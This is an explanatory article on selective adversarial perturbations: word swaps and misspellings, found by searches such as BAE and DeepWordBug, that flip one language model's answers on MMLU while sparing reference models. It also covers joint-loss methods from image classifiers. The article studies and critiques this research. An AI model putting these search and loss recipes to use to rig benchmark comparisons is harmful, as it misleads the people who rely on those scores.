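# Input perturbations that change one model's answer and leave other models' answers unchanged

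## What it means for a perturbation to be selective

A selective perturbation is a small edit to an input that changes one chosen model's answer but not other models' answers. The idea began with image classifiers. Since 2025, researchers have applied it to large language models and the benchmarks, or fixed sets of questions, used to score and compare them. Replacing a word in a benchmark question with a near-synonym sometimes changes a model's correct answer, though it shouldn't. If this happens to only one model, whoever chooses the wording can lower that model's score without changing its competitors' scores.

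In a hypothetical example, an experimenter asks four models "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun?" with the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Earth. The experimenter also asks them the same question with "go round" changed to "circle".

| Model | Role | Answer to the original | Answer to the edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | target | B | A |
| X | reference | B | B |
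| Y | reference | B | B |
| Z | unseen | B | B |

W is the target model, the one whose answer the experimenter wants to change. Its switch from B to A is a flip, which means any change of answer between the original and the edited item, including a change from wrong to right. X and Y are reference models. The experimenter queried them during the search and discarded every wording that changed their answers, so their unchanged answers in the table are expected. Z is an unseen model, on which the experimenter tried the edit only after the search was finished. Z's unchanged B is therefore much better evidence that the edit exploits something particular to W. If Z had also switched to A, the edit would still be selective relative to X and Y, but the claim that it singles out W would be doubtful.

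### Adversarial examples and transfer

The edit that fooled W is an adversarial example. *Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition* (Vakhshiteh, Nickabadi and Ramachandra, 2020) defines one as an intentionally altered version of a clean image that fools a machine-learning model, and the definition also applies to text. With images, the attacker adds a vector *n* to the pixel values *x* and looks for the smallest *n* that gives *x* + *n* a different label. Changes to pixels can be too small to see, but changes to words are visible, so text attacks, which alter characters, swap words or rephrase whole sentences, rely on extra rules about meaning and grammar to keep the edit small.

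How an attacker finds the edit depends on their access to the model. With white-box access, they have the model's weights and gradients, which show how to nudge an input to change the output. With black-box access, they can only send queries and see outputs, but they can still train or choose a stand-in model that imitates the real one, attack the stand-in, and hope that the result works on the real one too. An edit that works on a model other than the one it was made for is said to transfer, and Vakhshiteh and colleagues describe transfer as a common property of adversarial examples. Most attackers want transfer, but someone looking for a selective perturbation has to prevent it, because an edit that transfers from W to X, Y or Z is not selective.

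### MMLU and how a program reads an answer

The main experiments on language models use Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020). Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice material for the US Medical Licensing Examination. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores 25% on average.

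MMLU's test split has 14,079 questions, but work on selectivity mostly uses the development split, which has 285, five from each subject. Hendrycks and colleagues meant these as worked examples to place in a prompt before the real question. Dubrovsky, Gubina and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks*, attacked them instead because searching for edits across the full benchmark would have taken too much computation. With only 285 questions, each accounts for 0.0035 of accuracy, and five are too few to support a finding about any single subject. MMLU is also old and widely copied, and Dubrovsky and colleagues acknowledge that parts of it may overlap with the models' training data.

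A program then has to turn each model's output into a letter. Hendrycks and colleagues ended every prompt with "Answer:" and counted as the prediction whichever of A, B, C and D the model rated most probable as the next token (a word or a piece of one). The alternative is to let the model write and take the first valid letter. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) gives a practical reason to prefer this method: many commercial interfaces, including Anthropic's for Claude 3, do not provide token probabilities.

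Either method can record an answer the model did not give. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this happens with probabilities. The token the model would have produced first may not be one of the four letters, because the answer comes later in the sentence. The model may also favour "A" as the first word of a sentence, without meaning option A. For generated letters, Dubrovsky and colleagues' main comparison of models let each model produce a single token and marked any response without a valid letter as incorrect. Under that rule, an edit that makes a model begin with "The" instead of the correct "B" gets the response marked incorrect, even if the full answer would have been right.

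The scoring method can greatly change a model's measured accuracy. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) scored one model, recorded as Qwen3-14B, on the same 1,000 MMLU questions using different set-ups. Three compatible set-ups gave between 75.2% and 77.2%. A fourth, which scored the answer letter at the first position after a chat template (the wrapper text that marks whose turn it is), gave 21.1%, below chance. Verma attributes that score to a mismatch between the template and the scored position. The same kind of comparison produced a gap of 12.6 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B but only 1.6 on Mistral-7B. This variation is a problem for research on selectivity because a scoring method that works for one model but not another can produce a difference between them that is unrelated to the questions. Comparing original and edited items under one fixed method removes the constant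 part of the problem, but not the part that arises when the edit changes how a model begins its reply.

### The formal conditions, strict and loose

Dubrovsky and colleagues, writing in October 2025, state what a selective edit must achieve. Let *Q* be the original question, *Q′* the edited one and *y* the correct option. Write *M*ₜ for the target model and *M*₁ to *M*ₖ for the reference models. Then:

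- *M*ₜ(*Q*) = *y*: the target is right on the original;
- *M*ₜ(*Q′*) ≠ *y*: the target is wrong on the edited version;
- *M*ᵢ(*Q*) = *M*ᵢ(*Q′*) = *y* for every *i* from 1 to *k*: every reference is right on both.

The planet question meets all of these. Dubrovsky and colleagues use a looser condition later in the same paper. When they score candidate paraphrases, they reward a reference model for keeping its original response "regardless of correctness". *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, also defines selectivity by answers, requiring that the edit change the target's answer and preserve the other models' answers.

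A second invented item, with C as the correct option, separates the two conditions.

| Model | Role | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | target | C (right) | D (wrong) |
| X | reference | C (right) | C (right) |
| Y | reference | A (wrong) | A (wrong) |

Y gave the same wrong answer before and after the perturbation. The strict conditions reject the item because they require every reference model to answer the original correctly, but the looser condition accepts it because neither reference model changed its answer.

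The choice of condition limits how large an effect an experiment can find. In the tests by Dubrovsky and colleagues, Mistral-7B scored 0.59 on the original development questions, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.69 and Qwen2-7B scored 0.74. The strict conditions require all three models to be right at the start, so they can hold on at most 59% of the questions, however good the edits are. The looser condition requires only the target to be right at the start, so with Qwen2-7B as the target it can hold on up to 74%. A weak reference model therefore lowers the ceiling only under the strict conditions. The looser condition also seems closer to what "selective" is meant to describe, because whether Y was right at the start has no bearing on whether the edit disturbed it.

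Both versions cover only the models tested, so an edit can satisfy every condition above and still change the answer of an untested model.

### Accuracy drop, selectivity gap and flips

The conditions apply to one question at a time. For a whole benchmark, the two main measures are the accuracy drop and the selectivity gap. A model's accuracy drop is its accuracy on the original items minus its accuracy on the edited items, as a fraction of all items. (Dubrovsky and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their drops are negative.) The selectivity gap is the target's accuracy drop minus the largest drop among the comparison models.

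Dubrovsky and colleagues ran a word-replacement attack called BAE on two target models, without constraining the search to protect the reference models. With Qwen2-7B as the target, accuracy fell by 0.22 for the target, 0.08 for Mistral-7B and 0.09 for Llama-3.1-8B, a selectivity gap of 0.13. With Mistral-7B as the target, accuracy fell by 0.12 for the target, 0.06 for Qwen2-7B and 0.05 for Llama-3.1-8B, a gap of 0.06. They call an attack selective when the gap exceeds 0.10, so only the attack on Qwen2-7B qualifies. This threshold is a convention, not a mathematical result, and amounts to about 29 questions out of 285.

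The models in the comparison matter as much as the threshold. In the ICML paper, accuracy dropped by 0.38 to 0.44 on the three target models, by at most 0.04 on the reference models, and by at most 0.10 on unseen models. The gap is therefore at least 0.34 against the reference models and at least 0.28 against the unseen ones. The second gap better describes how specific the edits are.

Dubrovsky and colleagues classify outcomes by which models' scores change and in which direction. In a non-selective change, all the models' scores shift by similar amounts, as they would if the edit had made the question harder. In selective degradation only the target gets worse, and in selective improvement only the target gets better. Their formal conditions cover only degradation. For improvement, the target must answer incorrectly before the edit and correctly after it, and the signs in the gap must be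 reversed so that it equals the target's gain minus the largest gain among the other models.

All of these measures are averages, and an average drop can conceal a lot of movement. Suppose that after an edit a reference model loses 20 questions it used to get right, gains 17 it used to get wrong, and on 8 more exchanges one wrong option for another. Out of 285 questions its accuracy drop is 3/285, about 0.01, which looks like a model that the edits left alone. It has changed its answer on 45 questions, or 16% of them. In general, if *a* is the share of items that go from right to wrong, *b* the share that go from wrong to right and *c* the share that go from one wrong option to another, then

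accuracy drop = *a* − *b*, while flip rate = *a* + *b* + *c*.

The drop is a lower limit on the flip rate and says nothing about the upper one.

A perturbation can affect real models differently even when nobody designed it to be selective. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put about 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions and sampled each model 20 times per question with the padding and 20 times without. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the average accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-4.1 was unchanged to one decimal place. Its accuracy on individual questions moved up or down by an average of 4.3 percentage points, after a correction for sampling noise, and fell by 19.7 points on the worst-hit tenth of questions. Across pairs of models, the mean correlation between the per-question changes was 0.00, so the padding tended to help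 and hurt different questions for different models.

Counting flips alone would also mislead because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time never flips. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), which examines how the order of the options affects answers, reports that more accurate models flip less, with a rank correlation of −0.95. But a reference model with few flips may be either robust or consistently wrong, and we can distinguish the two only by checking its accuracy.

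### Earlier work and the question of priority

Research on fooling one model while sparing others predates the language-model experiments. *DeepXplore* (2017) presented a method for testing neural networks that starts from an input several networks classify alike, picks one network at random, and alters the input to change that network's answer while keeping the others' answers the same. Later that year, Kwon, Yoon and Choi (2017), in *Friend-safe adversarial examples in an evasion attack on a deep neural network*, proposed images that deceive an enemy's classifier on a battlefield while a friendly classifier still reads them correctly. They reported 100% success against the enemy and 100% accuracy for the friend on handwritten digits, and Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Friend-safe evasion attack*, reported the same figures on both digits and small colour photographs. The friend in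 these experiments was a reference model in the sense used here, because the method optimised each image against it, so its perfect score does not show how an unseen classifier would have performed. A 2019 method called "Face Friend-safe" applied the idea to face recognition. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (2019) looked for examples that transfer to copies of a model but not to independently trained ones, which would help an owner recognise a stolen copy. *With False Friends Like These, Who Can Notice Mistakes?* (2020) studied small edits that make a wrong classifier right, which selective improvement requires. Hyun Kwon, the first author of the friend-safe papers, also applied the scheme to text classifiers.

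Dubrovsky and colleagues write that they are, to their knowledge, "the first to formulate the problem of selectivity in adversarial attacks". As worded, that is wrong, because Kwon's friend and enemy are the same as their reference and target, and the friend-safe papers made protecting one classifier an explicit goal eight years earlier. Kwon also attacked text classifiers, so the claim would still be wrong if it were limited to text. The paper's reference list includes neither Kwon nor *DeepXplore*, which suggests an oversight. The limitations section claims only that the work is "among the first" to examine selective attacks on large language models systematically, and nothing in the earlier work contradicts that. The friend-safe experiments used classifiers with a fixed set of labels, whereas Dubrovsky and colleagues applied the idea to general-purpose language models and asked what happens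 to the models' order on a public benchmark.

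## Searching for an edit while checking the reference models

To search for selective edits, Dubrovsky and colleagues took two existing attacks, BAE and DeepWordBug, from the Python library TextAttack and added a rule that rejects any edit that changes a reference model's answer. The search otherwise runs much as it would against a single model.

### The four parts of a text attack

Replacing words to fool a model soon produces too many combinations to try. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) point out in *Searching for a Search Method* that a text of *W* words, each with *T* possible replacements, has (*T* + 1)ᵂ − 1 edited versions. For 20 words with ten replacements each, that is about 6.7 × 10²⁰. An attack can try only a few hundred or a few thousand of them, so most of its design goes into choosing which ones to try.

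*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides an attack into four parts. A goal function tests whether an edit has succeeded. A transformation generates possible edits, such as swapping a word for a synonym. Constraints reject edits that break a rule about grammar, meaning or length. A search method selects which words to change and in what order. In the paper's example of a successful attack, changing "Perfect" to "Spotless" in "Perfect performance by the actor" switched a classifier's rating from positive with 99% confidence to negative with 100% confidence.

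For multiple-choice questions, Dubrovsky and colleagues counted any answer other than the correct option as a success. To measure the search's progress before the answer changes, they converted each model's raw scores for A, B, C and D into probabilities. An edit that lowers the target's probability for the correct option from 0.9 to 0.6 is progress, even though the target still answers correctly. TextAttack skips questions that the target already gets wrong.

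Neither BAE nor DeepWordBug uses gradients, so an attacker with black-box access could run the same search, provided the interface returned a probability for each option. Dubrovsky and colleagues call the setting white-box, though, and they ran the models on their own machines.

Dubrovsky and colleagues let the search change the question and the system instruction (the text that tells the model how to answer), but not the answer options. TextAttack has a ready-made constraint for locking part of an input. Locking the options makes sense because rewriting the correct option could make it wrong, and a model would then be right to choose another. Allowing edits to the instruction is harder to defend, because a benchmark's publisher controls the questions, but the people who run it often write their own instructions. Dubrovsky and colleagues also mention an edit that turned the cue "Answer:"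 into "note", which leaves the question unchanged and may only have disturbed how the model began its reply.

### How BAE and DeepWordBug propose edits

BAE gets its replacement words from BERT, a language model that its developers trained to fill in blanks. Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020), in *BAE*, describe several versions, some of which also insert words. The version in TextAttack only replaces them:

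1. Delete each word in turn and measure how far the probability of the correct answer falls. Rank the words by the size of the fall.
2. Blank out the top-ranked word and take BERT's 50 likeliest fillers.
3. Discard fillers that are a different part of speech from the original word, or that change the sentence too much according to a program that measures similarity of meaning.
4. Query the target on each version that remains. If any of them flips it, keep the one most similar to the original and stop. Otherwise keep the one that lowers the correct answer's probability most, and move on to the next word in the ranking.

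The attack fails if it runs out of words.

Step 3 matters because BERT proposes words that fit the sentence, whether or not they preserve its meaning. Garg and Ramakrishnan give the example of "the food was good", where BERT may propose "bad". The similarity filter should catch this, but TextAttack's version of BAE skips the filter for texts shorter than 15 words, so it would let "bad" through in this example. Many MMLU questions are also short. For example, "Large triplet repeat expansions can be detected by" has eight words, although the text is long enough for the filter if the attack includes the instruction. TextAttack's version is stricter than the original code in one respect. It compares every edit with the original text, whereas the original code compared it with the text just before the latest replacement, so several small changes could add up to a large one.

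DeepWordBug (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018, *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*) misspells influential words. It finds them by replacing each word with an "unknown" marker and measuring the effect. It then swaps two neighbouring letters ("Computer" becomes "Comptuer"), or substitutes ("Computnr"), deletes ("Compter") or inserts ("Comnputer") one. TextAttack caps the edits at 30 single-character changes, counting a swap as two. A 20-word question will rarely reach that cap, even with every important word misspelled.

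DeepWordBug worked well against many models of its day because they looked words up in a fixed dictionary and treated anything missing from it as "unknown", so one wrong letter in effect erased the word. Gao and colleagues report that it reduced the accuracy of a word-based recurrent network by 68% on average. Current language models break an unfamiliar word into smaller pieces and so keep some of its content. Dubrovsky and colleagues think this is why DeepWordBug did less damage than BAE in their experiments.

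That may be right, but their comparison doesn't isolate it, because BAE also gets more chances. It can try up to 50 replacements for a word, while TextAttack's DeepWordBug tries four misspellings. The supply of candidates can greatly affect the success rate. When Yoo and colleagues ran one search method against a BERT classifier on Yelp reviews, it succeeded on 39.5% of the reviews with one source of synonyms and set of constraints, and on 93.2% with another. TextAttack's documentation advises against comparing its ready-made attacks directly for this reason.

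### Where the reference check goes

Suppose the experimenter from the planet example runs BAE against model W on "Which planet takes the least time to go round the Sun?" The correct option is B, Mercury. The ranking puts "least" first, and four of BERT's fillers get past the filters. (These answers are invented too.)

| Replacement for "least" | W (target) | X (reference) | Y (reference) | Outcome |
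|---|---|---|---|---|
| shortest | B | not queried | not queried | no flip |
| most | C | C | C | rejected |
| smallest | A | A | B | rejected |
| minimum | A | B | B | accepted |

"Most" reverses the question, so W is correct to switch to C, Mars. X and Y also switch, so the reference check rejects the edit. The check can therefore catch some changes of meaning that the similarity filter misses, as long as the reference models are good enough to change their answers in response. "Smallest" is only awkward, but it changes X's answer as well as W's. Only "minimum" changes W's answer without changing X's or Y's.

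The experimenter doesn't test X and Y on "shortest", because W still answers B and so this can't be the final edit. If "shortest" lowered W's confidence in B and no other candidate lowered it more, BAE may still keep it for now and change a second word. The experimenter needs to test X and Y only on the combined edit that changes W's answer. Testing them sooner could help, since a partial edit that already changes X's answer will probably lead to full edits that change it too, but this takes many more queries.

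TextAttack runs every candidate through the constraints before the search scores any of them, so a reference check written as an ordinary constraint queries the reference models on every candidate. Dubrovsky and colleagues wrote a custom constraint that tests whether the target model is wrong and the reference models are right. A constraint like this can skip the reference queries whenever the target is still right, if it tests the target first.

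But a constraint that includes the target's answer, read literally, rejects every edit after which the target is still right. The search could then never keep "shortest" as an intermediate edit, and it would find only edits that work in a single step from the original wording. It would miss two replacements that flip W together but not separately. Dubrovsky and colleagues don't describe their code in enough detail to tell whether this happened. Running the reference check after a flip, outside the constraints, avoids the problem.

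### Counting the queries

A hypothetical search can edit every word of a 20-word question, with ten candidates per word and two reference models. It tries every candidate and fails, because the six that flip the target model's answer all fail the reference check.

With BAE's ranking, the target answers the original question once, then 20 versions that each have one word deleted, then 10 × 20 = 200 candidates, for a total of 221 queries. The two references each answer the original once. Having them also answer every candidate adds 400 queries, while having them answer only the candidates that flip the target's answer adds 12.

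A plain greedy search tries every candidate for every word without any ranking, keeps the best one, and then repeats this with the remaining 19 words. This takes up to 10 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 2,100 queries to the target, plus one for the original.

| Search | When the references answer | Target queries | Reference queries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked | after a flip | 221 | 14 | 235 |
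| Ranked | every candidate | 221 | 402 | 623 |
| Plain greedy | after a flip | 2,101 | 14 | 2,115 |
| Plain greedy | every candidate | 2,101 | 4,202 | 6,303 |

These counts are close to worst cases. A search that succeeds on its third word stops after about 50 target queries, and TextAttack stores the outputs for texts it has already tried. At 623 queries per question, the search would take about 178,000 queries for the 285 development questions and 8.8 million for MMLU's full test split. Using BAE's 50 candidates per word would multiply these totals by nearly five.

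The extra queries in plain greedy search can raise the success rate. Yoo and colleagues attacked a BERT classifier using synonyms from the WordNet dictionary. On Yelp reviews, plain greedy search succeeded 63.2% of the time with an average of 1,480 queries, while ranking words by deletion succeeded 54.3% of the time with 238. On a set of shorter film reviews, plain greedy search succeeded 59.4% of the time with 69 queries, and ranking succeeded 54.0% of the time with 40. Benchmark questions are often short too, so plain greedy search may be worth the extra queries there. Ranking sometimes helped very little. Changing words in random order succeeded on 53.9% of the Yelp reviews and needed only 118 queries, because it skipped the ranking step. Ranking helped more with synonyms from another dictionary, HowNet, where success fell from 91.9% with ranking to 72.3% without it.

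It isn't clear which search Dubrovsky and colleagues used. They name "GreedySearch", which in TextAttack means the version without the ranking, but the library's standard BAE and DeepWordBug both use the ranking. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to settle this first, because the maximum number of target queries differs almost tenfold between the two searches.

### The experiment on Mistral-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B

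Dubrovsky and colleagues made each of the three models the target in turn and used the other two as references. They first tried 17 attacks from the library and kept BAE and DeepWordBug, which looked most likely to be selective. If they chose these attacks using the same questions as in the results below, those results somewhat overstate how well the attacks work, because the best two of 17 will have done well partly by chance.

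These are the accuracy drops without the reference check:

| Attack | Target | Target's drop | Other models' drops | Selectivity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Mistral-7B | 0.12 | Qwen 0.06, Llama 0.05 | 0.06 |
| BAE | Qwen2-7B | 0.22 | Mistral 0.08, Llama 0.09 | 0.13 |
| BAE | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.16 | Mistral 0.06, Qwen 0.05 | 0.10 |
| DeepWordBug | Mistral-7B | 0.12 | Qwen 0.02, Llama 0.04 | 0.08 |
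| DeepWordBug | Qwen2-7B | 0.15 | Mistral 0.04, Llama 0.05 | 0.10 |
| DeepWordBug | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | Mistral 0.01, Qwen 0.00 | 0.07 |

Dubrovsky and colleagues write that the differences between the target and the other models "rarely exceeded 0.05", but the smallest of the twelve differences in their table is 0.06. An attack on one model hurts that model most even when the attack isn't designed to spare the others. These runs are also a fair measure of transfer, because the search never queried the other two models and so could not select edits for their effect on those models.

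DeepWordBug is considered the weaker attack because it did less damage than BAE to two of the three target models. It did exactly as much damage as BAE to the third, Mistral-7B.

Both attacks reduced accuracy far less than BAE can with older classifiers. Garg and Ramakrishnan's word-replacement version of BAE cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on Yelp reviews from 95% to 31%. The largest drop here was 0.22, for Qwen2-7B, where BAE succeeded on about 63 of the 211 questions the model had originally answered correctly.

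With the reference check on, only three of the six runs have complete results for all 285 questions. A negative drop means a gain.

| Attack | Target | Target's drop | References' drops | Gap with check | Gap without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | Mistral-7B | 0.13 | Qwen 0.00, Llama −0.02 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| DeepWordBug | Mistral-7B | 0.12 | Qwen −0.01, Llama 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| DeepWordBug | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | Mistral 0.00, Qwen −0.01 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

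With Mistral-7B as the target, the check raised both attacks above the 0.10 threshold for calling an attack selective. A drop of 0.13 is about 37 questions, or 22% of those Mistral-7B had answered correctly. With Llama-3.1-8B as the target, DeepWordBug had little effect without the check and slightly less with it.

The other three runs contain figures that Dubrovsky and colleagues mark with a star. According to a footnote, these come from a college chemistry subset, and full results will follow in the final version of the paper. With DeepWordBug aimed at Qwen2-7B, for instance, the table lists an accuracy of 0.38 for that model and a drop of 0.36. These add up to 0.74, Qwen2-7B's original accuracy across all 57 subjects. The drop seems to compare edited chemistry questions with unedited questions from all subjects, which would mix the effect of the edits with the difficulty of college chemistry.

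One starred figure in the same run shows this. Mistral-7B has an accuracy of 0.40 and a drop of 0.02, which implies a starting point of 0.42, presumably its score on the original chemistry questions. Measured from its usual 0.59, the drop would be 0.19. If the other two models also started near 0.42, then Qwen2-7B's drop was about 0.04 rather than 0.36, and Llama-3.1-8B's was about 0.02 rather than 0.29.

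It isn't clear which chemistry questions these were. The development split has five, so accuracy on it can only be a multiple of 0.2, but the starred accuracies include 0.32, 0.38 and 0.44. Those values are consistent with MMLU's test split, which has at least 100 questions per subject.

Even if the reported numbers are correct, the starred runs would fail the paper's test for selectivity. The gap is 0.07 for DeepWordBug against Qwen2-7B and 0.03 for BAE against Llama-3.1-8B. It is negative for BAE against Qwen2-7B, because in the table Llama-3.1-8B loses 0.29 and the target loses only 0.27.

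That last run has another oddity, which isn't marked with a star. Mistral-7B, as a reference, lost 0.08 with the check on, the same as with it off. That is about 23 questions, and the check was meant to prevent such losses. Either the check failed in that run or the number was carried over from the earlier one. Dubrovsky and colleagues conclude that Qwen2-7B was the most vulnerable of the three models. The runs without the check support that conclusion, but the runs with it add very little evidence.

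*Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* later filled part of this gap. It reports results for the full development split, using a search that checks the reference models, with Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B as targets. The targets' accuracy drops by about 0.4, roughly three times the 0.13 drop for Mistral-7B. Only Llama-3.1-8B is a target in both papers, so it's hard to say how much of the larger drop comes from the models and how much from the search.

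### Why a small reference drop is weak evidence

The zeros in the reference column mostly show that the check worked, so they are not the main finding.

The search keeps an edit only if both reference models answer the edited question correctly. If questions with no such edit stay in the benchmark in their original wording, this rule guarantees that neither reference's accuracy falls. Accuracy can rise, because an edit can pass even if a reference answered the original question incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's gain of 0.02, about six questions, may come entirely from the search selecting edits on which it happened to do well.

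The drop for the target, Mistral-7B, is far more informative. It was 0.13 with the check and 0.12 without, so protecting the other two models did not measurably weaken the attack. For many questions, then, some edit affected Mistral-7B and not the other two. If the three models had shared all their weak points, every edit that flipped Mistral-7B would also have flipped Qwen2-7B or Llama-3.1-8B, the check would have rejected them all, and Mistral-7B's drop would have been zero. The check only removes options, so it cannot improve an exhaustive search, but it can improve a greedy search by forcing it onto a path that happens to work better. The difference of 0.01 is only about three questions.

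If the check makes a reference drop impossible, any drop above zero needs an explanation, including the 0.04 in the 2026 paper. Failed searches are one possible cause. BAE keeps its best partial edit as it searches, so a search that never flips the target's answer can still end with half the question rewritten. If that text replaces the original in the edited benchmark, the reference models are tested on wording that never passed the check.

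Another possibility is a mismatch between the search and the final test. Dubrovsky and colleagues guided the search with the probabilities of the four answer letters but scored a single generated token, so a reference model could pass the check during the search and still lose credit in the final test by beginning its reply with "The".

The check is also pass-or-fail, so a reference model that gives B a probability of 0.31 and A 0.30 passes, and so does one that gives B 0.95. A trivial difference in the prompt or the hardware could later change the first model's answer. Because the search tries many edits and keeps those that pass, it will keep some that passed this narrowly.

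### Strict checks, loose checks and more references

Dubrovsky and colleagues added a constraint to TextAttack that requires a reference model to answer correctly after the edit, whatever it answered before. This constraint matches neither their strict conditions nor their looser one.

If a reference model gets a question wrong however it is worded, the constraint rejects every edit to that question, as the strict conditions do. The looser same-answer check can still allow edits to such questions, but it rejects any edit that changes a reference's answer from wrong to right, which the constraint can allow.

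Under the strict conditions, adding reference models lowers the maximum success rate an attack can reach. If the three models' mistakes were independent, all three would be right on only 0.59 × 0.69 × 0.74 = 30% of the original questions, and adding a fourth model with a score of 0.60 would cut that to 18%. Real models tend to get the same questions wrong, so the true shares are probably higher.

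Every added reference model also makes each edit less likely to pass, even under the same-answer check. Suppose an edit that flips the target's answer has a 90% chance of leaving any one reference model's answer unchanged, independently of the others. It passes with *k* references with probability 0.9ᵏ. Only one edit has to pass, though, and the search may find several that flip the target's answer to the same question. With six such edits, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − (1 − 0.9ᵏ)⁶.

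| References | One flipping edit passes | At least one of six passes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | over 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.59 | over 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.54 |

On these assumptions, going from two references to five barely lowers the attack's chance of success, and even with 20 the chance is above one half. The real chance could be lower, because if a reference is unsure about a question, most rewordings may change its answer, and six edits are then not six independent chances. It could also be higher, because an edit that leaves one reference's answer unchanged will probably do the same for a similar reference. For the same reason, a second model from the same family makes the search only slightly harder and gives only slightly more assurance that the edit is specific to the target, so references that differ from one another are a stricter test.

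An experimenter can also relax the check by letting some references change their answers, which makes more edits acceptable. When Dubrovsky and colleagues tried this with paraphrases of whole questions, the references lost more accuracy but the target's score hardly changed. The paraphrases also drifted further from the original questions. In that experiment at least, the strict check was not what limited the damage to the target.

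## Combining the models in one loss function when gradients are available

The reference check is pass-or-fail, so it doesn't detect an edit that lowers a reference model's probability for its answer without changing that answer. Suppose the search on the planet question finds two partial edits that don't yet change any model's answer. The first lowers W's probability for Mercury from 0.90 to 0.55 and X's from 0.90 to 0.45. The second lowers W's to 0.60 and X's only to 0.88. BAE would keep the first edit because it lowers W's probability slightly more, even though it lowers X's further still. A search that maximised X's probability minus W's would keep the second edit, which scores 0.28, over the first, which scores −0.10.

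Researchers working on image classifiers have used combined scores of this kind, called loss functions, since 2017. They usually had white-box access to all the models, so they could use the score's gradient to adjust every pixel at once, whereas a search over words has to try candidates one by one.

### How the gradient steps work

A common method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which in these attacks climbs the loss despite its name. If *xₜ* is the image after *t* steps and *L* is the loss, the next image is

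*x*ₜ₊₁ = Clip(*x*ₜ + α · sign(∇*L*(*x*ₜ))).

Each step of the attack changes every pixel value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The Clip function then keeps each value within ε of its original and within the valid range of 0 to 255. With α = 1 and ε = 8, each step changes a pixel by at most one brightness level, and no pixel ends up more than eight levels from its original value.

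The following invented figures show how raising each of three pixels by one level would change two models' probabilities for the correct label.

| Pixel | Target's probability | Reference's probability | Ordinary attack | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.004 | −0.003 | raise | raise |
| 2 | −0.001 | −0.003 | raise | lower |
| 3 | −0.003 | +0.001 | raise | raise |

An ordinary attack on the target raises all three pixels. The target's probability falls by 0.008, and the reference's also falls, by 0.005. A joint attack maximises the reference's probability minus the target's, so it lowers pixel 2, which affects the reference more than the target. The target's probability then falls by 0.006, a quarter less than before, and the reference's rises by 0.001. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values to adjust, so a joint attack has many opportunities for such trade-offs.

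### Adding the targets' losses and subtracting the references'

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-Transferability*, gave a general formula for any number of models. For a single model *f*, an image *x* and its correct label *y*, their loss is

*L*(*f*, *x*, *y*) = −*z*ᵧ + log Σ exp(*z*ⱼ), summed over every label *j* other than *y*,

where *z*ⱼ is the model's score for label *j*. If these are the raw scores that the model later converts into probabilities, and *p* is its probability for the correct label, the loss equals log((1 − *p*)/*p*). It is zero when *p* is 0.5 and grows as the model becomes more wrong. The combined loss is

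*L*\* = Σ λᵢ *L*(*f*ᵢ, *x*, *y*) − Σ λⱼ *L*(*f*ⱼ, *x*, *y*),

where the first sum covers the attacked models (the targets) and the second covers the protected models (the references). The weights λ set how much each model counts. Changing the minus sign to a plus would produce the opposite kind of attack, one that tries to fool every model. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) does this with PGD, maximising the average loss of several models so that a single image fools all of them.

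Wang and colleagues tested their formula on three image classifiers with different architectures: ResNet50, VGG16 and DenseNet121. The table gives results for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. "Before" refers to an ordinary attack on the target alone, and "after" refers to an attack using the joint loss. Each figure is the percentage of images on which the attack fooled the model.

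| Target | Reference | Target, before | Target, after | Reference, before | Reference, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | VGG16 | 99.87 | 99.63 | 50.28 | 0.58 |
| VGG16 | ResNet50 | 99.65 | 99.29 | 37.93 | 0.22 |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | 99.92 | 99.86 | 52.83 | 0.29 |

The attack worked almost as well when it protected two models instead of one. With ResNet50 as the target and both other models as references, it still fooled ResNet50 on 99.26% of images, VGG16 on 0.70% and DenseNet121 on 0.20%.

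As with the word searches, the target's figure is more informative than the references'. The attack's success rate on ResNet50 fell by only 0.24 percentage points when it also had to leave VGG16's answer unchanged, so nearly every photograph had some perturbation that fooled ResNet50 but not VGG16.

Wang and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 32 levels, an eighth of the full range. They chose this high limit because larger changes transfer more easily to other models, which gives the joint loss more transfer to suppress. But a high limit also gives the attack more perturbations to choose from, so these results don't show that the method would separate the models as well with changes too small to see.

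The method worked slightly less well on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide. When the attack on VGG16 had to leave both other models' answers unchanged, its success rate fell from 97.98% to 93.99%. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference between the two datasets to the size of the search space, and a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust.

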